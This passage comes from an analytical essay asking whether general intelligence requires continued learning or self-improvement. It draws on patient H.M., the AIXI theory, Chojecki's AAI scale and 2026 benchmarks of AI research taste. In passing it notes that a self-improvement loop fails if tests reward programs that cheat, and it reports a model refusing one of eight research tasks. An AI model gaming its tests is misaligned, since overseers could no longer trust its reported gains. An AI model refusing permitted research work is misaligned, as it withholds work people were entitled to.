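Milner and her colleagues attributed the early rise to his having fewer seizures. Before the operation, he sometimes had a dozen minor ones in a single two-hour test.

Molaison could also adapt within a session. In 1962 he took a card-sorting test with changing rules, the kind of test on which GPT-5 scored zero. He completed all six stages, and he made unusually few of the errors that come from sticking to an old rule, perhaps because he quickly forgot it. By the end he didn't realise he had changed his method.

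### What he could still learn

Molaison could still learn some things in a lasting way. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He got better over three days, though he never remembered having done it before. Milner and colleagues also showed him fragmentary drawings of objects and repeated the test an hour later. His errors fell from 21 to 11, a reduction of 48 per cent, compared with an average of about 78 per cent for other men of his age.

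Molaison found it much harder to learn a route. People of similar age and intelligence learned a maze with 28 choice points in fewer than 25 attempts, while he showed no improvement in 215. The researchers then covered most of the maze, leaving a route short enough to hold in mind. He learned it after 155 attempts and still remembered much of it six days later, but learning it didn't help him with a slightly longer one.

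He also retained a few facts. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had lived in for eight years, and he knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated. But after six months in a sheltered job, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames, he could not describe the work or the place where he did it.

Researchers usually conclude that the brain stores skills separately from memories of facts and events. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that this is too simple, since Molaison could improve at tracing the star in the mirror only because the experimenters explained the task to him each time.

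### Did he lose his general intelligence?

Scoville and Milner wrote that the operation had not impaired Molaison's general intelligence, which is true in the sense psychologists usually give the term. But an IQ test takes only an hour or two and consists of puzzles that people solve on the spot and questions about things they learned years ago, so a person who will forget the whole session by evening loses few marks. Molaison's scores show that he could still reason and use what he knew, but they could hardly have revealed that he could no longer form lasting memories.

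Another of Scoville's patients, a doctor known as D.C., had an IQ of 122 after a similar operation. He could describe his medical training in minute detail, but after six weeks in a new hospital he thought he had arrived the night before. Even without the psychotic illness that the operation was meant to treat, he could not have practised safely, because he would have forgotten each patient as soon as he turned to the next.

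So the capability criterion gives different answers depending on which capabilities count. Molaison was above average on tests that fit into a single session, but he would have failed at most jobs, even those he was clever enough to do, because nearly all work depends on remembering what happened yesterday. A definition can therefore require lasting memory without mentioning learning, by including realistic work among its tasks.

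The learning criterion is also unclear about how much learning it requires. Molaison meets it if learning a new rule within an hour is enough, but not if he must be able to take up a new profession. He understood complicated sentences and jokes, and most people would still call him generally intelligent after talking to him. This suggests that the everyday idea of general intelligence depends mainly on what someone can understand and work out now, and that the ability to keep learning is separate, though very valuable.

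One objection to drawing conclusions about AI from Molaison's case is that he had learned normally for 27 years. His vocabulary, arithmetic and manners all came from that time, so his case shows only that general intelligence can persist after most lasting learning stops, not that it can develop without such learning. But a language model also learns a great deal before its developers freeze it, so the comparison is stronger than it first seems.

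The case of a woman known as H.C. comes closer to testing whether intelligence can develop without normal memory, because her hippocampus was about 30 per cent smaller than normal, apparently from before birth. *Patterns of preserved and impaired spatial memory* reports that she had poor memory for events but normal general knowledge, so she must still have learned and kept a great many facts. Nobody has grown into a capable adult without any lasting learning, if only because that would mean never learning a language.

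The other objection is that Molaison was never completely frozen. *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain* (Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues, 2014) found about two cubic centimetres of hippocampus left on each side. However, Scoville had removed nearly all of a neighbouring region that connects the hippocampus to the rest of the brain, and earlier researchers doubted that the remaining tissue could work. Whether or not that tissue was the reason, Molaison kept some skills and a few facts, whereas a frozen model without notes keeps nothing from one session to the next. Within a session, though, a model can keep whole books in its context, while Molaison could repeat only about six digits and lost what he was holding in mind when he was distracted.

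"Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I" argues that the patient had trouble with language as well as memory, although Milner and colleagues had found his understanding of language undisturbed. If he did, he is a less clear example of intelligence without memory than textbooks suggest.

### Ageing and self-improvement

Ordinary ageing separates learning from capability more gradually. Raymond Cattell, one of the psychologists behind the theory that *A Definition of AGI* uses, distinguished fluid ability, used to solve new problems, from crystallised ability, which draws on acquired knowledge. In comparisons of adults of different ages, average fluid ability falls gradually from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold steady or keep rising until late middle age or beyond. These comparisons probably exaggerate the decline because older generations had less schooling.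 Studies that follow the same people over time tend to find that it starts later.

A bookkeeper of 60 may therefore be better at her job than she was at 25 but slower to learn an unfamiliar card game. She has improved by the capability criterion, at least within her profession, but has probably declined by a measure like Chollet's, which rewards learning from little experience. IQ scores don't show this kind of decline because testers compare people with others of their own age. Molaison's IQ was 112 both at 29 and in his early seventies, but this doesn't mean he could solve equally hard problems at both ages.

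Nobody thinks the bookkeeper stopped being generally intelligent when her fluid ability peaked. She kept learning about her clients and the tax rules, but this persistent learning did not raise her general ability, so it was not self-improvement in the sense meant here. People can improve their thinking somewhat through education, usually with a lot of help from teachers. But no one has redesigned their own brain to make it more capable and then used the better brain to design the next improvement. A strict self-improvement criterion would therefore exclude every human.

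Loosening the criterion to include any rise in general ability does not help much. A healthy eight-year-old would then qualify because her reasoning improves every year, but her mother would not because hers no longer does.

Humanity as a whole more plausibly improves itself, through writing, schools and science, but then the general intelligence would be a civilisation, not any of the people in it. Someone could also apply the criterion only to machines, because engineers can copy and edit software in ways they cannot copy and edit a brain. That may be a sensible way to single out machines whose abilities could grow very quickly, but the case for it can't depend on a comparison with human intelligence.

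## AIXI: an ideal agent that learns everything and never improves

Human beings may be a poor guide to whether a general intelligence has to keep improving, because nobody knows how close they come to the limit of what a mind could do. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described such a limit in 2000 when he defined AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power. On average, AIXI does as well as any agent could across every environment that a computer could simulate. Hutter and Shane Legg later used the same mathematics to define intelligence. AIXI learns, but by their definition it cannot become more intelligent.

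### Intelligence as success in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence, many of which describe someone who pursues goals in partly unknown surroundings and therefore has to learn. They condensed these definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

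An agent can be a program, an animal or a person. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a chess game or an office. In each round the agent receives an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and responds with an action. The rewards determine the goal. In chess, for example, a win might earn 1 and everything else 0.

The formula adds up the agent's results in all environments and gives simpler ones more weight:

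Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, as a rule that gives an action (or the probabilities of several actions) for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions |
| μ | An environment |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
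| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, or the length of its shortest program in bits |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score, written with the Greek letter upsilon |

An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024. At 20 bits, the weight is about one in a million.

Some weighting is necessary because nobody can take an ordinary average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because people generally consider it good reasoning to prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Since the weights are unequal, the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to this measure.

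Narrow systems get low scores. Deep Blue would get high rewards in chess but few elsewhere, and chess has only a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. However, the scale has no point at which general intelligence begins. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the scale only as a rough guide, although Legg and Hutter are among its co-authors, and defines AGI separately, as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

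The definition is a capability criterion in form, because it counts only the rewards an agent earns, however it earns them. In practice an agent has to learn in order to score well, because it doesn't know at the start which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that it depends on how much time the agent has. Solving a hard problem immediately is mostly a matter of experience, while solving it by endless trial and error may take little intelligence. They therefore reward agents for learning quickly. Chollet's measure also rewards fast learning, but it lowers a system's score for built-in knowledge.

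### How AIXI chooses what to do

AIXI first treats every computable environment as a possible description of its world. It gives simpler environments higher probabilities, much as in the formula. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that predicted the observation become more likely and those that ruled it out get probability zero. It then calculates how much reward every possible plan would bring in each remaining environment, averages the results weighted by probability, and takes the first action of the best plan. It repeats the whole calculation in the next round.

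AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because its best plan includes trying something unfamiliar whenever the information is likely to gain it more reward than it loses by trying. No agent scores higher, because AIXI maximises the same weighted average that the formula measures.

AIXI is not the best agent in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving system would drive much better than AIXI, but would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

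### Ten rounds with two levers

A small game shows how an agent can learn while following a rule that never changes. In each of ten rounds, the agent pulls lever A or lever B. One lever gives a reward of 0.1 every time and the other gives nothing. A gives the reward in one environment, and B gives it in the other. The two environments have equal weight, so an agent's score is the average of its total rewards in the two.

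| Rule | Total if A pays | Total if B pays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Start with A and switch after a miss | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Start with A and switch after a miss, with memory erased every round | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that switches after a miss loses only one round, in the environment where B gives the reward. No agent can score more than 0.95, because the first pull is a guess and must be wrong in one of the two environments. AIXI's method would give the same result if these were the only possible environments. Each would start with a probability of one half, and a single pull would show which was real.

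By the second round, the switching agent has learned something, but anyone could have written out its rule for the first two rounds in advance: with no history, pull A; if A paid, pull A again; if A missed, pull B. The agent's behaviour changes because its history grows, while the rule stays the same.

If someone erases the agent's memory before every round, each round looks like the first, so the agent pulls A every time. Its score falls back to 0.5, although its rule still includes the instruction to switch. A frozen language model without saved notes likewise starts each session as if it were the first, because its weights amount to a fixed rule for responding to text.

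An agent with a fixed rule can even keep learning forever. Suppose the game never ends and the paying lever changes occasionally without warning. An agent that switches after every miss will keep adjusting by the same rule. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formalises this by showing that every agent can be described as searching through a set of basic behaviours, such as "always pull A" and "always pull B", and defining a continual learner as one whose search never stops.

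### Learning and changing the rule

Replacing "always pull A" with "switch after a miss" raises the score from 0.5 to 0.95. This is self-improvement only if the agent, rather than an engineer, makes the change. But an agent that already switches after a miss has nothing to gain from a different rule, and AIXI is in the same position across all computable environments.

If general ability means the Legg-Hutter score, AIXI fails the self-improvement criterion, so the most intelligent agent that the theory allows would not count as general. A weak agent whose score kept rising slowly would pass. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses tic-tac-toe to illustrate an upper limit. The game has a perfect strategy, and nobody can play more intelligently than by following it. It would be strange to say that a perfect player had not mastered the game because she had stopped improving.

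Part of this result comes from how Legg and Hutter measure intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formally states their measure of an agent's intelligence as the value the agent can expect from the starting time onwards. This score covers the agent's whole life, including everything it will learn. Even a program that rewrites its own code counts as a single rule with a constant score, because the rewriting is just another way its history affects its later actions. A constant score is therefore no evidence that an agent does not improve itself, and AIXI is special instead because no other rule scores higher.

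The theory can still represent self-improvement. After an agent rewrites its own program, a tester could start the new version afresh in every environment and compare its score with the original's. Most agents could score much higher, and Hutter thinks agents weaker than AIXI would probably improve themselves because this would bring them more reward. He doubts that humans are near the top of the scale, though he cannot rule it out.

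A defender of the self-improvement criterion could reply that it was meant only for agents with room to improve. But then the criterion needs an exception for agents that are already good enough, and under that exception a high level of ability can make an agent general whether or not its ability is still rising.

What counts as the agent also matters. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure together. They would compare a trained model only with a copy of AIXI that had received the same training data. AlphaZero's weights changed constantly as it played against itself, but the program that adjusted them stayed the same. The agent's rule therefore changed if the agent is the network, but if the agent is the whole training program, it learned by one fixed rule.

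### Does it matter that nobody can build AIXI?

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every environment. Even with those values, finding the best plan would take impossibly long.

Programs that people could write in principle can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a version of the theory in which later rewards count for less. A program could store AIXI's choice for every possible history up to some round and then do anything at all. If that round is late enough, the remaining rewards hardly affect the score. The program would be enormous, since a table covering twenty rounds with ten possible observations per round would need more than 10²⁰ entries. But a program within 0.001 of the maximum score could gain no more than 0.001 by improving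 itself, so the argument against the self-improvement criterion doesn't depend on an agent that is impossible even in principle.

### The choice of weights

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the reference machine. Legg and Hutter argue that translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. They admit that changing the language can still change how agents rank.

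Leike and Hutter show that the effect can be drastic. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 0.02 a round, and someone picks a language that makes AIXI 99 per cent confident that pulling lever B even once will end all rewards for good. AIXI gives the remaining 1 per cent to a world in which B safely gives 0.1 a round. Over ten rounds, AIXI expects a total of 0.2 from pulling A but only 0.01 from pulling B (a 1 per cent chance of 1), so it pulls A. A gives 0.02 in both worlds, so receiving that reward doesn't change AIXI's probabilities, and it keeps pulling A without ever finding out whether B is better.

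With constructions of this kind, Leike and Hutter prove that a version of AIXI using one language can score close to the minimum when the tester uses another. They also prove that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some language. They consider the languages in these proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The example also shows that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids, so it doesn't literally learn everything.

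The effect may be milder in practice. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test whose environments are randomly generated programs in a language with only a handful of commands. They expected the choice of language to matter for ordinary learning programs, though perhaps not enough to make the test useless. It should matter little for very powerful agents if they can first train on sample environments.

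The preference for simplicity is also open to dispute. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. Some bias toward simplicity is unavoidable if the weights add up to a finite total. Only finitely many environments have programs of any given length, so very long programs must together get very little weight. But the weight need not halve with each extra bit.

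These problems are serious for anyone who wants a single correct ranking of agents, but they weaken the argument about self-improvement much less. A different language or weighting would put a different agent at the top, and that agent would also have no better rule to adopt.

### Agents with limited computers

The formula does not account for how much time, memory and energy an agent uses. Pei Wang has defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter call such conditions "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that the definition need not mention limited resources if every real agent has them, and that if some agent had unlimited resources, it would be odd to call it unintelligent for that reason. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

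This objection bears more directly on self-improvement, because an agent with limited resources can usually gain from improving itself, perhaps by finding a faster algorithm or obtaining a bigger computer. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of the theory, considers a computable version of AIXI that would match any agent using up to a given amount of time per round, though it would need some constant multiple of that time to do so. Raising the time limit could make such an agent more intelligent.

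Any particular computer still limits performance. Only finitely many programs fit in its memory, so at least one of them has the highest score. That program could do better on a larger computer, but not by rewriting itself.

A related weakness is that AIXI is not part of the world it acts in. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI considers only computable environments, and since AIXI itself is not computable, none of them can contain it. It therefore cannot represent the possibility that one of its actions will alter its own program. They mention a 2025 extension that lets agents reason about environments containing agents like themselves. Because the original theory leaves out self-modification, it is a poor guide to how useful self-modification would be to a real machine. But the argument against the self-improvement criterion requires only that ability has an upper limit and that an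 agent can be at or very near it.

### Intelligence as a process of becoming

*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) makes a more fundamental objection. Legg and Hutter define what it means to be intelligent, and their definition assumes an agent with a clear boundary, an environment and a goal. Weinbaum and Veitas, who are interested in what it means to become intelligent, think this leaves out the process by which agents, boundaries and goals take shape, as when a baby learns to talk. They also count finding or forming a problem, which comes before solving it, as intelligence.

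If intelligence is a process of developing and changing, AIXI lacks something essential, because it has no history of development and its goal of maximising reward never changes. This objection, unlike those about computability and weights, directly challenges the idea that an agent following a fixed rule could be fully intelligent.

But Weinbaum and Veitas say their concept complements the established one. Someone could accept their concept as an account of where intelligence comes from and still judge a finished agent by what it can do. Their concept also supports the self-improvement criterion less than it seems to, because an agent can form new goals and ways of making sense of the world without becoming more capable overall.

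## A scale on which AGI must improve itself

AIXI would fail any definition of AGI that requires a system to keep raising its own ability. The most explicit such definition comes from the Autonomous AI (AAI) scale, which Chojecki proposed in November 2025. The scale runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-4 ("Full AGI"), and a system must improve itself to rank above AAI-1. The idea of numbered stages comes from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract.

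### Capability gained per unit of resource

Testers score a system from 0 to 1 on ten qualities: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, control of a robot body (optional for software), accuracy about the world, and output for its cost. They combine the scores into one capability figure, C, using a weighted geometric mean in which self-revision has the largest weight.

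The self-improvement coefficient, κ (kappa), is the capability a system gains for each unit of resources it uses. Between two tests, it is:

κ = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (R₂ − R₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the capability scores at the two tests. R₁ and R₂ are the total resources the system has used by each test, including computing time, paid services and the time of human operators, converted into one unit. If the score rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while the system uses 4 units, κ is 0.005. Chojecki prefers κ to a rate per day because a daily rate also depends on the budget. If this system uses 2 units a day, its score rises by 0.01 a day, and doubling the budget would double that rate without making the system any better at improving itself.

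The formula alone doesn't show who made the improvement. The self-revision score therefore compares the revised system with a frozen copy. In Chojecki's example, a system adds a new search index and its test score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. The frozen copy's score also rises, from 0.78 to 0.80, so only 0.04 of the gain counts. Testers multiply this by the system's share of the work of proposing, making and checking the change. If people had proposed the index and the system had done the rest, the default share would be two thirds and the credit about 0.027. Testers must also undo the change and confirm that the gain disappears.

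### The gates from AAI-0 to AAI-4

Each level has minimum conditions, called gates. These are the main ones:

| Level | Name | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AAI-0 | Fixed automation | Autonomy of at least 0.95 on scripted work; almost no planning; no self-revision |
| AAI-1 | Agentic language model | Autonomy of at least 0.5 on bounded tasks; planning of at least 0.3; at least three tools, with 60 per cent success when conditions change slightly; no self-revision |
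| AAI-2 | Self-improving AI | κ above 0 for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain; some self-revision; keeps 80 per cent of its capability for seven days while its surroundings change and nobody repairs it |
| AAI-3 | "Baby AGI" | κ at or above a set rate, κ*, in several domains; planning of at least 0.7; coordination of at least 0.5; memory of a project over at least 30 days; finds a new kind of tool and learns to use it |
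| AAI-4 | "Full AGI" | Equal to human professionals in every family of tasks; planning of at least 0.9; coordination of at least 0.7; κ at or above κ* sustained across domains; costs competitive with expert teams |

AAI-4 combines the capability, learning and self-improvement criteria. The required self-revision score rises from anything above zero at AAI-2 to 0.4 at AAI-3 and 0.6 at AAI-4.

The scale's numbers are still unsettled. κ* has no value yet, because testers are supposed to publish one before each round of testing. Chojecki describes the test tasks without releasing them, and the paper places no real system on the scale because its example scores are invented. The formula for C is also inconsistent with one of those examples. C is a geometric mean, so a zero for self-revision, which every AAI-1 system has, should make a system's capability zero. But the invented language model gets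 0.40 despite a zero for self-revision.

Chojecki also proves a theorem that an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-4, and then a further level for superintelligence, after using a finite amount of resources. The theorem assumes that every score below its target keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources. For example, a planning score of 0.7 that gains at least 0.01 per unit must reach its target of 0.9 within 20 units. This assumption rules out a plateau, so the theorem is not evidence that real systems will avoid one.

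### A steady 0.90 and a rise from 0.30 to 0.37

Suppose System A scores 0.90 on the tests in every domain and scores the same a week later. System B starts at 0.30 in one domain, writing database queries, and gains 0.01 a day by revising its own methods. Each system uses one unit of resources a day.

| | Start | After seven days | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, every domain | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 ÷ 7 = 0 |
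| System B, database queries | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.07 ÷ 7 = 0.01 |

System B passes the improvement condition for AAI-2 and System A fails it, although A writes much better queries. If B also meets the other conditions for AAI-2, it ranks above A. Those conditions include a generality score of at least 0.3, so a program that improved at only one game, as AlphaZero did, would not qualify.

Another difficulty for System A is that no score can exceed 1. If κ* were 0.01, a system at 0.90 could meet it for only ten more units before reaching 1. Chojecki recognises that gains near the top look too small, and offers an alternative scale on which halving the remaining shortfall always counts as the same amount of progress. On that scale, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.75. But the official gates don't use it, and a system with perfect scores could not improve on either scale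 unless testers wrote harder tests.

The gates give similar results for people. An experienced surgeon who is as good this week as last week has a κ of zero, at least in surgery. A student who teaches herself statistics and improves every day would pass the improvement condition for AAI-2. Neither could reach AAI-4, which requires both professional skill in every family of tasks and continued improvement across domains.

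Suppose a company's engineers update its AI assistant every month for two years and then stop. The assistant's level doesn't change, because the engineers proposed and made all the improvements. Its self-revision score was zero throughout, so it was never above AAI-1. After the updates end, the assistant might pass one of the tests for AAI-2 by keeping 80 per cent of its capability for a week while websites change their layouts and software libraries change versions. But it would fail the level, because AAI-2 also requires a system to improve its own abilities.

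### The mathematical sequel

*The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki's December 2025 sequel, doesn't require self-improvement until AAI-4, so System A could rank higher than before but still not reach AGI. The sequel also redefines κ as capability gained per unit of time. A κ near zero means the system has plateaued, and a negative κ means it is getting worse. A plateaued system therefore cannot be AGI on this scale, however capable it is.

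The sequel describes improvement as a loop with three parts. A generator produces candidates, a verifier scores them, and an updater changes the system accordingly. A coding model might write ten versions of a program and run tests to see which of them work. Training would then make it more likely to write programs like the successful ones. In simplified form, the average gain from one round is:

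gain ≈ ηS − ½η²N

The size of the change is η, S measures how strongly the results point towards improvement, and N measures the harm from random errors in producing and checking candidates. If η is 0.1 and S is 1, the model gains 0.05 when N is 10 but loses 0.05 when N is 30. With a smaller change of 0.02, it gains about 0.014 even when N is 30. Smaller changes help only if the errors average out, so they won't help if the tests consistently reward programs that cheat.

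The loop also covers ordinary training, including training on human feedback, so a positive κ alone does not show that a system improved without people. AAI-4 requires autonomous improvement, but the sequel doesn't repeat the earlier paper's method for calculating how much of the work the system did.

### Older versions of the idea

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. One of the shortest is Roger Schank's, from 1991: "Intelligence means getting better over time." It doesn't specify what must get better or who must improve it. A spam filter that learns from its users' corrections meets this definition, but it is still narrow.

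Peter Voss, who recalls choosing the term AGI with Goertzel and Legg, described intelligence as the ability to learn anything, and wrote that an AGI must be a system that "can improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning". The word "can" makes this requirement weaker than AAI-4. A system that could improve itself but had no current need to would meet Voss's definition, whereas testers using the AAI scale would have to observe continuing gains.

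These two definitions are unusual in the collection. Many others mention learning or adapting, which a system can do without becoming more capable in general. The psychologist H. Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" comes close, but someone could have that capacity all her life without it ever increasing. When Legg and Hutter looked for what the definitions had in common, they listed interaction with an environment, success at goals and adaptation to new circumstances, but not self-improvement.

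More recently, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We From AGI*, divided AGI into three levels and required self-improvement only at the highest level. "Embryonic AGI" matches or beats people on particular benchmarks, as GPT-4 did. "Superhuman AGI" can fully replace people in real-world tasks, but people still have to develop it. "Ultimate AGI" can take a vague goal and evolve without any human intervention. Feng and colleagues call this last level idealised and possibly unattainable. Since the other two also count as AGI, a system that stopped improving could still be AGI in their sense.

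### A separate name for self-improvement

*A Definition of AGI* avoids the problem by separating AGI from "Recursive AI", its name for a system that could do all AI research without people. A system could match a well-educated adult, and so count as AGI, without being able to run an AI laboratory, since most well-educated adults can't. In principle, a system could also automate AI research but be unable to tell which of two musical notes is higher, which would make it Recursive AI but not AGI.

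*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, lists recursive self-improvement as one of eight definitions of AGI. Under that definition, a system must automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. The review mostly uses AGI to mean human-level performance at most economically valuable work, and it notes when a forecast uses another definition. It still treats the automation of AI research as an important warning sign. It says planners would need to revise any assumption that AGI was a long way off if AI systems substantially automated more than half of that research.

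Separate names for human-level AI and self-improving AI are useful in practice. Someone who hears that AGI has arrived may want to know whether it can do their job, or whether AI is about to advance much faster. If "AGI" can mean either kind of system, they can't learn either of these things from the announcement.

### What "self" refers to

Suppose a company releases three models that score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and each of the first two helps to build the next. Capability rises by 0.20 over the series, but each model's weights are frozen at release, so the first still scores 0.50 after the third comes out. κ is therefore positive if testers treat the series as one system and zero if they test any one model.

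The AAI scale could accommodate either view. Chojecki counts fine-tuning as self-revision if the agent starts it, and expects AGI to come more easily from many coordinated agents than from a single model. A company's successive models might therefore qualify as one system. If that system also included the company's human researchers, almost any successful laboratory would count as improving itself. If it included only the models, testers would have to work out how much of each gain the models produced.

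Companies don't always make this distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes OpenAI's February 2026 description of GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". An earlier version of the model could have helped with later stages of the work, but the finished model could not have helped to create itself. The word "instrumental" is also consistent with a great deal of human work.

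Building a more able successor without human researchers counts as self-improvement in the sense used here, even though the older model itself does not improve. Whether a model improves itself or builds a better successor hardly matters for forecasting the pace of AI, because a more able system results either way. It matters more for classifying a particular model, which may contribute a great deal to AI research without its own abilities ever changing.

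### AI doing AI research in late 2026

By 2026, AI systems were reportedly automating much of the research and development inside the leading laboratories. That work involves writing code and running experiments, but it also requires what researchers call taste, the judgment to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the experimental part of taste by giving models eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

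The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40, it was twice as efficient.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, at about one thirtieth of the cost. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its result was almost the same when Jaffe and Sherburn scored everyone on the other seven.

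Whether progress has accelerated depends on the measure:

| Measure, relative to the best expert | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in using experimental computing | 14 months | 3 months |
| Quality of the final result | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

A model can improve quickly on the first measure by reaching a good solution sooner, even if its final solution is only slightly better. The faster trend would matter most to a laboratory short of computing power, but it is weaker evidence that models are finding better solutions.

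TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, because Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems. They also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which may make the models look better than they would in other research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a judgment closer to choosing what to work on by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. The test measures agreement with experts' preferences, and the experts may be wrong about which project would succeed.

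Neither test shows a model improving itself. TasteVal's trend is across 20 successive models, released between 2023 and 2026, that people helped build. But a model that designs experiments well could take over more of the work of building its successors. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into an existing forecasting model. The forecast probability that better research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that the trend will continue and that results on eight small tasks carry over to research at the leading laboratories.

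## A hypothetical human-level system that stops improving

The office system in the original puzzle does any desk job as well as a trained adult, and a year later its general ability is the same. Forecasts of runaway progress assume that capable AI systems will build better ones, but this system does not. Quite different machines fit this description, so whether the system counts as general depends partly on why it stopped improving.

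### Five ways to stop improving

Suppose five companies each install a system that has passed the same set of tests at the level of a trained adult.

- The forgetful system keeps nothing between sessions and starts every morning from the same state.
- The steady learner picks up new jobs as a person does. It can learn a shipping firm's accounts in a few months and remember them, but the next equally unfamiliar job will take it just as long.
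- The maxed-out system also learns new jobs and can redesign itself, but it has tried thousands of changes and none has raised its general ability.
- The blocked system learns new jobs too, and could build a better version of itself. Its owners won't pay for the computing power, or won't allow it.
- The unsupported system relied on monthly updates from its developers, who have gone out of business.

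| System | Capability criterion | Learning criterion | Self-improvement criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | General if every test task fits into one session | General only if learning within a session is enough | Not general |
| Steady learner | General | General | Not general |
| Maxed-out | General | General | Not general |
| Blocked | General | General | Not general, unless being able to improve is enough |
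| Unsupported | General until its work changes too much | Same verdict as before the updates stopped | Not general, and never was |

The forgetful system, like Henry Molaison, could pass short tests but fail at most desk jobs. The unsupported system never met the self-improvement criterion, because its engineers made all the improvements.

### Stored skills and the ability to learn

One argument against counting the forgetful system as general is that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little experience, as in Chollet's definition, rather than a store of skills. On this view, a system that acquired its skills slowly and can acquire no more lacks general intelligence, however many skills it has.

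The argument draws on what people ordinarily mean by having a skill. Suppose a frozen program beats a professional in a five-game match of a strategy game. Over a hundred games, the professional will probably find a weakness, and the program will keep losing to the same trick. When people say that the professional can play the game, they partly mean that she can cope with an opponent who tries something new. Kriuk similarly requires any plausible AGI to learn tasks from about as much experience as a person needs. Current systems need several orders of magnitude more on most tasks.

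However, this objection combines two complaints, that a system learned slowly in the past and that it cannot learn now. The steady learner may have needed a million years' worth of reading before its release, but it now learns new jobs as fast as a person would.

A system with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 while playing them, although its weights did not change. A system that doesn't retain what it learns might likewise adjust to an opponent's trick by the third game, then fall for it again the next morning.

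Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only the forgetful system and perhaps the unsupported one, because the other three learn new jobs as people do. The argument therefore supports the learning criterion but gives no reason to require self-improvement.

### The amount a system can do and the rate at which it learns

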